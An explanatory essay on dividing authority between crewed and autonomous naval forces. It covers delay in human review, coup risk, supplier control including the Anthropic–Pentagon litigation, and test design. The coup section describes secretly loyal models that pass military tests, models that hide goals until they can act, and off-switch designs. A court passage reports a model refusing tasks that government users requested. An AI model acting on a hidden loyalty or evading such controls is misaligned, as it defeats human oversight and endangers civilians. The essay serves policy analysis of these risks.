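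A bill that three members of the House introduced in July would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that doesn't use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). A separate source helps catch errors that AI systems share, but checking it takes time. If the check added a minute to each of the 40 reviews M does an hour, those reviews would take 70 minutes instead of 30.

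### When waiting costs lives

Delay can also kill people. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot, and The Cipher Brief article argues that requiring approval in a mass attack could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Suppose 12 explosive drones will reach the tankers in one minute, and two reviewers can approve two shots in the first 45 seconds but can't approve the rest in time. Ten drones would get through, and M would have little basis for claiming that human review had made the convoy safer.

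US policy leaves room for this argument. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive says that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further, saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A September memorandum from Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. However, the memorandum covers getting equipment approved and into service, and does not change the rules for using it in operations.

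The argument is strongest for drones like those that Octopus attacks, because they have nobody aboard, they arrive in seconds, and few other things fly like them. Even then, the Patriot shootings show that automatic defences can shoot down friendly aircraft, so M should permit automatic fire only in a block of air that H's helicopters have left. The argument is much weaker for the attack craft drifting beside a fishing boat with a failed engine, because ten minutes are available and there is no need to decide in a second.

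That leaves crewed craft that are moving fast, close to civilians and less than two minutes from a tanker. M should keep a reviewer free for these cases, even if searches elsewhere have to wait. While the reviewer decides, the nearest boat can steer between the craft and the tanker without firing. M may lose the boat, but nobody is aboard it.

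## Limiting what one commander or supplier can control

Because M's boats have no crew, M can steer one between an attack craft and a tanker without asking sailors to risk their lives. For the same reason, no sailor could refuse if M sent armed boats into the harbour of its own capital. The arrangement so far assumes that H, M and the companies that supply them are all trying to get the convoy to its destination. It also needs limits in case one of them has a different aim.

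### Why a small staff removes a check

An officer who wants to overthrow a government normally needs some soldiers to seize the ministries and others to stay in their barracks. Many may refuse, and any of them may warn someone about the plot. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that soldiers' reluctance to take part has checked leaders throughout history and that replacing soldiers with machines could remove that check.

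Suppose a general needs 20 officers for a coup, and each has a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the general needs only two officers and a set of valid keys to an autonomous force, that probability rises to 81 per cent. The real difference is probably smaller, because plotters choose people they trust. The force doesn't have to be large, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

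A force like M's still depends on people to refuel the boats, load the guns and repair the radios. These people can also refuse, but their refusal has no effect until the fuel or ammunition runs out.

Forethought describes several ways one person could gain control of such a force. Its designers might train the machines to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. Somebody at an AI company might train a model to secretly serve one person while passing the military's tests. A hacker might take over many machines through a weakness they share.

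Open loyalty is already dangerous with current AI, because M's boats obey whoever holds M's key. Secret loyalty is more speculative. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expected detection to become harder if AI took over developing new models, because fewer people would see how each one was made.

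Machines that refuse unlawful orders could restore part of the check. But a coup often begins with a dispute about what the law is, and Forethought admits it isn't obvious what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree.

### Forethought's five proposals

Forethought calls its rules preliminary and is unsure which would work best. Five of them would change how M's force is organised.

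| Proposal | How it might work for M | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different systems report to different officers | Five officers each hold the keys to 8 boats and 32 aircraft, and M gives orders through them | M appoints five friends |
| Large groups need several approvals | M needs two more signatures to send over 40 vehicles out of the strait | The approvers all owe their jobs to one person |
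| Several suppliers | No company's software runs more than a third of the vehicles | All the suppliers build on the same AI model |
| A separate off-switch | An officer outside M's command can disarm the force | The plotters jam the signal, or an enemy steals the key |
| Human troops alone handle domestic unrest | M's vehicles may not fire on people at home, except foreign invaders | A leader calls the protesters invaders |

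Forethought presents separate officers and multiple approvals as alternatives. With separate officers, the usual chain of command remains, and a senior commander can move a large force only through human subordinates. With multiple approvals, the machines act as one large group, but several people must approve its orders, and a court might be able to veto unlawful ones.

Separate officers would limit M's control only if somebody else appointed them and M couldn't replace them overnight. Their keys would also have to be separate in practice. If one server at M's headquarters stores all five keys, whoever administers that server controls the whole force. So does anyone who can send an update that adds a master key.

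Forethought suggests asking for more approvals when an order changes a force's larger objectives, though several approvals would be far too slow for individual shots. M could therefore command freely inside the strait but need extra signatures to take the force elsewhere. Preparing to send 100 vehicles to another sea takes hours, so waiting 20 minutes for two more people adds little delay. As with approvals for an attack, the extra signatures are a much weaker safeguard if the signatories share the same information or the same boss.

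Forethought wants the off-switch to be hard-coded, so that it doesn't depend on a trained model behaving as its developers hoped. On one of M's boats, a simple circuit could cut power to the gun when it receives a valid signal. The boat should keep steering, as with an abort. But a plotter can block a radio signal with a jammer. It would be safer to reverse the switch, so that the guns work only if an officer outside M's command renews permission every 24 hours. Jamming would then leave the force disarmed once the permission expired. If the officer renews it just before the convoy sails, enemy jamming during the few hours of the passage won't disarm the boats.

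If one officer controls whether the force's permission to operate is renewed, a traitor in that post could disarm the force just before a battle. Two people from different institutions could hold this power instead, with either able to renew the permission. Disarming the force would then require both to withhold renewal, even when the purpose was to stop a coup.

Forethought describes the domestic ban as more speculative than the rest. Software can check whether a boat is inside national waters, but not whether the people in front of it are citizens or invaders. A ban on firing would also be insufficient, because 160 armed aircraft circling a parliament might coerce it without firing. The limit should therefore cover where armed vehicles may go as well as when they may shoot, and lifting it during a real invasion should require several approvals. The proposal also assumes that the state keeps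 enough human troops to deal with an insurrection, an assumption that becomes less likely to hold as machines replace those troops.

### What research on coups supports

Rulers have long guarded against their own armies by keeping a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, outside the army's command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. A state would be counterbalancing if it put H's warships and M's machines under separate authorities so that neither could seize power.

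De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, used 16 case studies and data on countries' security forces over time to study counterbalancing, in which a ruler uses a second armed force to check the regular army. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who had done this. De Bruin's 2020 book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, adds that the second force can cause so much resentment in the regular army that it provokes new attempts. The book's dataset covers 100 countries, according to New Books Network. An earlier conference paper found that counterbalancing frequently backfires in this way, according to a summary from Hamilton College.

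A guard can reduce the number of successful coups and still do more harm than good if attempts become more frequent. In a hypothetical example, a country without a guard has ten coup attempts in a century, and half succeed. With a guard it has 14, and 30 per cent succeed. The government then falls about four times instead of five, but people in the capital live through four more attempts. Some of the extra attempts in countries with guards might have happened anyway, because rulers who already expect a coup are the most likely to create a guard.

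The case studies are more useful for M because they help show why counterbalancing works. De Bruin concludes that it works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist the plotters, and less by making it harder for forces to coordinate. Members of a presidential guard, for example, may lose their jobs or lives if the president falls. M's boats have no such motive, and would be used against a coup only if the people holding their keys ordered it. If a country's two rival forces were both autonomous, its safety could depend on the courage of two officers and their small staffs. Counterbalancing probably works better between a crewed force and an autonomous one, because H's ships carry hundreds of people who might resist.

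Obstacles between forces may matter more for machines than De Bruin found they do for people, though this is an inference from how the boats work. A colonel can persuade a neighbouring regiment to join a coup or stay in its barracks, but M can't control H's drones without H's key. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* opens with a passage from De Bruin's book about plotters who prepare so well that they take power just by announcing it. Such a bluff works on soldiers who don't want to be on the losing side, but the boats ignore any broadcast without a valid signature.

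If a command for autonomous forces takes money and ships from the navy, naval officers may resent it much as regular soldiers resent a presidential guard, because the resentment comes from the people in the older force. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could cause such a quarrel in a country where a coup is otherwise very unlikely. If the command kept directing its machines in operations, it would also put many of the country's machines under one officer, which is another reason to let regional commanders direct them.

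### How coup prevention can weaken an army

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied how such precautions weaken armies in battle. The book compares the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iran and Iraq during their war of 1980 to 1988. Rulers who worried mainly about coups tended to promote loyal officers over able ones, restrict training, keep decisions at the top and discourage officers from talking directly to neighbouring units. Their armies then struggled with complicated battles, even when they had good equipment.

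Iraq provides some of the best evidence because it had the same ruler before and after the change. After serious defeats in 1986, Saddam Hussein relaxed these practices in part of the army, above all the Republican Guard, and those units fought much better in 1988. By then Iran was exhausted and Iraq was using chemical weapons heavily, so better organisation doesn't explain the whole improvement.

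Two of these costs would be smaller for machines. Autonomous boats don't win promotion by flattering the president, although a president can still choose a loyal but incompetent M. Rulers restrict training partly because exercises put armed troops on the move, but M's software can practise in a simulator while its guns are unloaded.

The problems caused by central decisions and poor communication would be at least as severe for M. Its aircraft find targets for its boats, so a rule that stopped two groups from exchanging data would leave half the force unable to find targets within seconds. Forethought's separate officers could have this effect if each group did not share its information. To avoid it, the groups should share what their sensors detect and keep only the right to give orders separate.

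Saddam's change of policy also suggests that the strictest limits should apply away from the fighting. M's force could need several approvals to leave port armed or approach a city, but only M's approval once it is in the strait. The coalition commander's authority over H and M should end when the last ship is through, because an officer who permanently commanded both would undo the separation between them.

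### The supplier's means of control

Dividing a force among five officers does little good if one company can change how all of it behaves. A supplier has at least five ways to affect what M's boats do.

| Means | What the supplier can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Make the model refuse some tasks or do them in a certain way | M's staff test the model first, though they can't test every situation |
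| Usage terms | Forbid some uses in the contract | The supplier may be unable to see what M does |
| Updates | Change the behaviour of every vehicle at once | M can decline to install them |
| Hosting | Read requests, or slow or stop the service | M can run the model on M's own computers |
| Withdrawal of service | Stop providing new models, repairs and advice | M can keep using the old model if the contract allows it |

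Another company may host the model, since many AI developers rent computers from cloud providers. M's staff should find out who could switch off the machine it runs on. If that machine is aboard the boat, there may be nobody outside M's force who could. If it is in a data centre ashore, the cloud provider can switch it off and a jammer can block the boat's connection to it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

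In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, went to court over these means of control. The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had used a version of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work since March 2025, and that July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. In the autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

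Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it wanted to.

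The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide, within the law, how the country fights. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, warned that the company could disable or alter a model during an operation if it thought someone had crossed its red lines. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

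On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its products. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the service. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

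In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, or see what its users typed. The usage terms were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It could change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere in mid-operation and relied instead on a loss of trust. Lin noted that, just after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The law at issue in the case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit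 the definition.

On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled the opposite way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. In one such instance, according to Lin, a public health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem.

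The majority defined a risk by "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Katsas thought the Pentagon had reason to fear that a defence system might "fail to engage" because of restrictions in the model's training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she believed Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

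The two rulings mostly concern different questions, because one law requires hostile intent and the other, on the majority's reading, does not. But they conflict on the motive for the ban. Lin found that it was retaliation for speech, while Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The Pentagon's threats before the designation support Katsas's account of how the dispute began. The breadth of the February orders supports Lin's finding, because they covered agencies with no military role and barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic, even outside defence.

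Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until the court does so, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

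The appeals ruling could reach ordinary software too. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) argues that a company could now count as a risk because it can send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. That test seems far too broad for punishing companies, but it is a sensible way to draw up M's authority table, because M's staff need to know who can change or stop the boats, regardless of motive.

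On the facts Lin set out, Anthropic could influence the next model by training it but could not control a model already in use. The Pentagon still had reason to worry that tests might miss a refusal that appears only in an unusual battle, but the government conceded that this worry would apply to any supplier's model. A supplier that openly lists what its model will refuse is also easier to plan around than one whose model fails without warning. If M's supplier says that its software isn't reliable enough to choose targets near fishing boats, M should want to know that before sailing.

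The same restrictions also affect the risk of a coup. Forethought counts a supplier's terms of service among its safeguards because a government can't change them alone. The Pentagon objects to them for that same reason, since nobody elected the company. Forethought is also wary of suppliers, and thinks company leaders are the people most likely to create a secretly loyal model. Limits on domestic use would be safer in a law that several institutions enforce than in one company's policy, which its executives could change or a government could pressure them to drop.

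### Comparing the remedies

M's government could reduce a supplier's power in four main ways, but each remedy makes something else worse.

| Remedy | Risk it lowers | Risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Locally held models | The supplier or host stops the service during an operation | A leader removes the model's refusals unseen, or an enemy captures a copy |
| Several suppliers | One company's fault or hidden loyalty affects every vehicle | At least one supplier has a fault, and vehicles work together less well |
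| Review of updates by both parties | Either party changes the force secretly | An urgent repair waits for a signature |
| Contractual limits | The parties disagree about a use when it is too late to settle it | People rely on a promise that nobody can check |

Locally held models, which Nichols also recommends to military units, largely remove the threat of a sudden cut-off. But the supplier can no longer monitor them, so an engineer on M's staff could secretly retrain the local copy to drop its limits. M's government can make this harder by taking a digital fingerprint of the approved model, a short number calculated from the whole file that changes if anyone alters the file. Forethought suggests storing such fingerprints in several safe places and checking them regularly. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the model since its approval, but it can't reveal a secret loyalty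 that was there from the start.

Using several suppliers makes a serious fault somewhere in the force more likely, but a fault throughout the force less likely. Suppose each of three companies independently has a 2 per cent chance of delivering a model with a serious hidden fault. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98³, or nearly 6 per cent, while the chance that all three do is less than one in 100,000. If all three build on the same underlying model and the fault is in that model, the chance of losing the whole force goes back up to 2 per cent. Forethought therefore asks for AI from several independent developers, as well as several manufacturers. M also has to make sure that boats from different suppliers can interpret one another's messages.

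If both parties must sign an update, the supplier can't change the boats without M's approval, and M can't remove a safeguard alone. But if the enemy finds a way to blind the boats and the supplier has a repair ready by midnight, M's staff may still need a day to test it, and the convoy can't wait that long. A sensible exception would let M restore the previous approved version with one signature, since both parties have already reviewed it. This helps when a new update caused the problem, but not when the previous version has the same weakness.

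A contract works best for questions the parties can settle before an operation. It can specify what the model will refuse, who may see the test results and how long the supplier must continue the service after a dispute. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems, so a notice period of at least six months seems reasonable. Requiring a call to the company for permission during an attack seems unreasonable, because it would add another approver when M may have only 90 seconds.

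For the strait, M should carry a tested model aboard the boats, accept no updates during the passage except a return to the previous version, and give H a list of what the model is known to refuse. M's government should use more than one developer if it has the resources for the extra testing, and should make sure M isn't the only person who can change the software. H's liaison officer could hold the approved fingerprints and compare them with those on the boats before the convoy sails.

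## Testing whether the arrangement works

Matching fingerprints show that M's boats carry the approved software, but the staffs must try the arrangement to find out whether H's staff will understand a refusal at three in the morning, or whether ten boats will turn back when two orders conflict. They should start with cheap tests that endanger nobody.

### From paper to sea

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends starting with small experiments and building up to realistic exercises. A simulation can cover a great many situations because it simplifies them, while a test at sea is accurate but slow and expensive. H and M could build up in five steps.

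| Step | What happens | What must be true before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Each staff separately applies the authority table to 60 invented cases | Both staffs name the same officer in every case, and that officer agrees |
| Simulated messages | The two headquarters' computers exchange messages about simulated vehicles | Every message gets the right reply, and no vehicle acts on an order from an unauthorised sender |
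| Both staffs | Officers run a whole night's passage with simulated vehicles, including a change of watch | Officers answer within the agreed times and give only orders that the table allows |
| Real vehicles | Unarmed boats and aircraft join the frigates, a few at first and then all 200 | Delays and position errors are no larger than planned, and an order to stop reaches every vehicle |
| Faults | A test team breaks things without warning | Every fault gets the expected response |

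For the paper step, the staffs can use system-theoretic process analysis, which involves asking four questions about each order. What happens if nobody gives it? What if somebody gives it wrongly? What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence? What if it lasts too long or not long enough? When the staffs apply the last question to H's abort, they find a gap. Only M may restart an attack, so a boat that loses contact with M just after an abort would hold fire for the rest of the night.

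The guidebook describes a team that used this method on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some of these issues involved ambiguous handovers between the person and the software, where H and M are also most likely to have trouble. The guidebook warns that the results depend heavily on the analysts' skill, so two staffs new to the method may find fewer issues.

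The staffs may have to repeat an earlier step because of what they learn in a later one. If they assumed that a boundary change takes 10 seconds to reach the boats, but it takes 40 at sea, the safety margin grows from 250 metres to 850. The ten reserved boats then need about 42 seconds to reach the line instead of 12 or 13, and the staffs have to rerun the simulations with the new figures. According to the guidebook, when live and simulated results disagree, the simulation's assumptions are usually at fault.

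If it is Monday and the convoy sails on Thursday, the staffs won't have time for all of these tests. They should still check the table, exchange simulated messages, rehearse together for one night and test the stop order on real boats in harbour. They can then leave anything they haven't tested out of the plan. For example, if the ten boats have never practised crossing, the two forces can stay in separate areas, with more of H's frigates on the exposed side.

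### Six faults to introduce

The test team should test each fault in simulation first, then at sea with unloaded guns. Both staffs know that faults will occur, but not which ones or when. A safety officer on each side knows the plan and can end the test.

| Fault | What the test team does | Expected response | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late boundary change | Delays a new boundary by 90 seconds for five boats | The boats stay behind the margin, and the frigates wait until M reports the new water clear | A frigate and a boat enter the same water |
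| Two conflicting tasks | Has H send the ten reserved boats across and M's government recall them ten seconds later | All ten go home, and H's screen shows the gap they leave | The boats split up, or H still counts on them |
| False identity | Sends an order signed with an unknown key, and sails a launch that transmits the number of one of M's boats | The boats reject and report the order, and H's screen warns that two vessels share a number | A boat obeys, or H's gunner treats the launch as a friend |
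| Missing approver | Calls M away during an attack | M's watch officer decides after 15 seconds | Nobody decides, or a boat fires without approval |
| Lost headquarters | Cuts every link to M's control ship | The boats keep to their existing permissions until the deputy takes command, at least five minutes later | Some boats obey M and others the deputy, or the deputy doesn't know what M promised H |
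| Unannounced software update | Sends the boats harmless new software with only the supplier's signature | The boats refuse it, and M's staff tell H | A boat installs it, or H learns about it only from the logs |

A false identity is easier to catch when it uses an unknown key than when it uses a stolen one, which the boats will obey. The team should therefore measure how long M's staff take to notice and cancel a stolen key. Attacks of this kind need specialist testers. Jamison (2026) reported in March, in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, that the Pentagon had issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development.

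Once the staffs can handle each fault alone, the team should test the faults in combination. The Tornado was brought down in 2003 only because several faults occurred at once. Six faults make 15 possible pairs. One plausible pair is losing contact with a headquarters and receiving a boundary change late, since the same jammer could cause both.

Some exercise nights should have no faults. Officers who expect trouble in every exercise may start to see faults that aren't there. If H's staff abort a sound attack on a night without faults, the team should count that as a failure too.

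The guidebook also recommends runtime assurance, a separate program on the vehicle that monitors the autonomous software and takes over before the vehicle does something unsafe. This lets testers try riskier situations. But they should record every takeover as a failure of the autonomous software, or the boats will look better than they are.

### What to count

Five measures cover most of what H and M need to know, and they can be checked, unlike a report that "the staffs worked well together." The limits below are examples that the staffs would have to adjust to the threat.

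| Measure | How to count it | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accept a request | From H's request to an answer from M's staff, ignoring the automatic receipt | 20 seconds for 19 urgent requests out of 20 |
| Unauthorised actions | Actions in the logs that no permission covered at that moment, by people or machines | None |
| Unexplained refusals | Refusals without a reason, or with a reason that the logs contradict | One per 100 requests |
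| Differences between the two pictures | Vehicles that are missing from one screen, shown over 100 metres apart or labelled differently at a random moment | Two of M's 200 vehicles |
| Time to stop every unit | From M's order until the last vehicle holds fire | Ten seconds |

Averages can hide serious failures. If 199 vehicles hold fire within four seconds and one boat takes 90 seconds, the average is under five seconds, even though that boat could have kept firing for a minute and a half. A request that M never answers has no acceptance time, so an average would leave it out, and the team should count it as a failure.

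The two screens can also agree and both be wrong, because H gets most of its information about the boats from M. The test team therefore needs its own record of where every vehicle was.

Staffs can improve some of these numbers without improving the arrangement. M could accept every request immediately and later withdraw half of its acceptances, so the team should count withdrawals. A force could also avoid unauthorised actions by refusing every task. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, similarly says that technical measures of AI may not match its performance in operations. The team should therefore also count how many simulated attack craft reached the tankers.

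The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, calls for some similar measures, including response time and how often a system performs unintended tasks. It also calls for measuring how well users can predict what the system will do. H doesn't operate M's boats but needs to predict their behavior just as much. At random moments, the team could ask H's watch officer where a group of boats will be in a minute, then compare the answer with where they actually are.

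### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the team runs 300 independent trials, with weather, traffic and requests chosen at random from what the staffs expect in the strait, and nothing fails. The failure rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all 300 succeed is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01,

so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. An arrangement that failed more often than that would have less than one chance in 20 of producing such a clean record. One that failed once in 200 trials would still have a 22 per cent chance.

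A 1 per cent failure rate may be too high, because M's software proposes 120 actions an hour and would average more than one error an hour at that rate. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to 0.1 per cent, the team would need about 3,000 clean trials. A single failure in the original 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

Computers can run thousands of simulated passages, far more than two staffs can rehearse. If each trial takes both staffs a full night, ten nights without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Rehearsals are still worth holding, mainly because they reveal faults that the staffs can fix, but a few of them can't show that failures are rare.

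### Why the same scenario doesn't count twice

If the team runs one scenario 300 times, it learns a lot about that scenario but little about any other. Suppose M's software fails whenever it encounters low cloud and a fishing fleet together, which happens on 5 per cent of nights. If every run takes place on a clear night, the team will record no failures and miss the problem.

The calculation can roughly allow for this. If the team runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the software fails, it has only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 per cent. With a single scenario it is 95 per cent. The real limit would usually fall between these figures and the 1 per cent, because radio delays and officers' decisions vary from run to run. Officers also remember a scenario, so they do better on its tenth run than they would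 in an unfamiliar one. The 160 aircraft in one run don't count as 160 independent trials, because they share software and weather.

The guidebook also warns against repeating identical conditions. It estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action, which is too many to test. It suggests using simulation to find the conditions where performance starts to break down, and running the expensive live tests in those conditions. This is a good way to find faults, but those trials are no longer a random sample of nights in the strait, so the team should keep a separate random set for estimating the failure rate.

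Somebody other than the two staffs and the supplier should choose the scenarios, because people, like software, can do well on familiar examples and badly on new ones. For software, the manual therefore requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see.

### When a result expires

The 300 trials tested one version of the software. If the supplier then corrects how the boats recognise fishing vessels, the correction may also change how they recognise attack craft, and the 1 per cent limit no longer applies to the new version. Testers check for this with regression testing, repeating earlier tests after a change to see whether anything has stopped working. H and M should agree beforehand how much to repeat. A new message format might require repeating only the simulated exchanges, while a new recognition model would require repeating every step that depends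 on it, in addition to any new review under Directive 3000.09.

The manual requires test plans to record when developers retrain a model and which tests must follow. It also tells testers to support rolling back to an earlier version if a new one causes problems. After a rollback, M can rely on the earlier version's test results only if the rest of the arrangement is unchanged. An update to H's display, a new watch officer or a different enemy jammer could make those results a poor guide.

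### US guidance and the Navy's new centre

In the US system, manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The 2024 manual binds the Pentagon's own testers, but it excludes generative AI, such as language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If M's planning software used a language model to interpret orders, the manual's procedures would not cover that model, even though it may well be the part most likely to surprise H.

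The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025, and the guidebook on autonomous systems followed in September. The September guidebook states that it is guidance rather than a directive and that measures for human-machine teams are not yet mature. It also recommends testing after a system enters service, because many of the most serious failures are very rare.

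The Pentagon's binding policies are further behind, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) concluded in December that they needed updating. They omit early involvement of testers, iterative testing, digital copies of the system and continuing feedback from users, according to Executive Gov, and GAO made 13 recommendations. The September guidebook already recommends the first two of these, so a programme manager can find good advice but may not be obliged to follow it.

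On 24 September 2026 the US Navy opened its Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center in Virginia. Its three missions are to develop ways to fight with uncrewed systems, train sailors, and field and test new technology (Harper, 2026, *Navy creates warfighting development center in Virginia*). The tests are to include realistic threats and poor or blocked communications. Admiral Caudle wants to judge success by how much combat power the Navy can repeatedly produce, not by how many prototypes it demonstrates.

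The centre could be a good place to test an arrangement like H and M's. *US Navy stands up hub to prepare unmanned systems for combat* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Caudle counts "authorities, and command relationships" among the things that turn a prototype into combat power. The centre will also help set the limits within which machines operate when they lose contact with people. *U.S. Navy Establishes RASWDC To Accelerate Unmanned Systems Integration* (Naval News, 2026) explains that the centre belongs to Fleet Forces Command, while a separate office buys the systems. That separation should make it easier for the centre to report bad results, although it also has orders to get new systems to the fleet quickly.

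According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*, the centre won't command existing uncrewed units. It therefore can't settle a dispute between two commanders at sea. It is also still working out its own command structure. If H and M came from different countries, M's government would have to agree to let an American centre see M's limits, software and failures.

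### Results from joint tests

H and M have few published figures to compare with their own, and those from the Allied IMPACT trials are for one operator in charge of every vehicle. The US and Portuguese navies have also tested controlling several kinds of uncrewed vehicle from one centre. DVIDS's *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* presents this as a way for a single operator to command them all. In another US naval exercise, one company's software linked eight systems from five other suppliers in a resupply scenario, according to DVIDS's *Artificial Intelligence, Unmanned Vehicles Work in Sync During Naval Technology Exercise*. These tests are more relevant to whether the machines can exchange messages than to what happens when one commander refuses another.

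The most useful test would give two commanders separate forces and let each refuse the other's requests. Its report would list every request, refusal, unauthorised action and failed attempt to stop a vehicle. Neither the Allied IMPACT trials nor the official accounts of the AUKUS exercises provide such a list. Navies have reasons to keep some details secret, such as how long M's boats take to stop, because an enemy could use them. But allies could share the counts with each other and publish at least the number of trials and how many failed.
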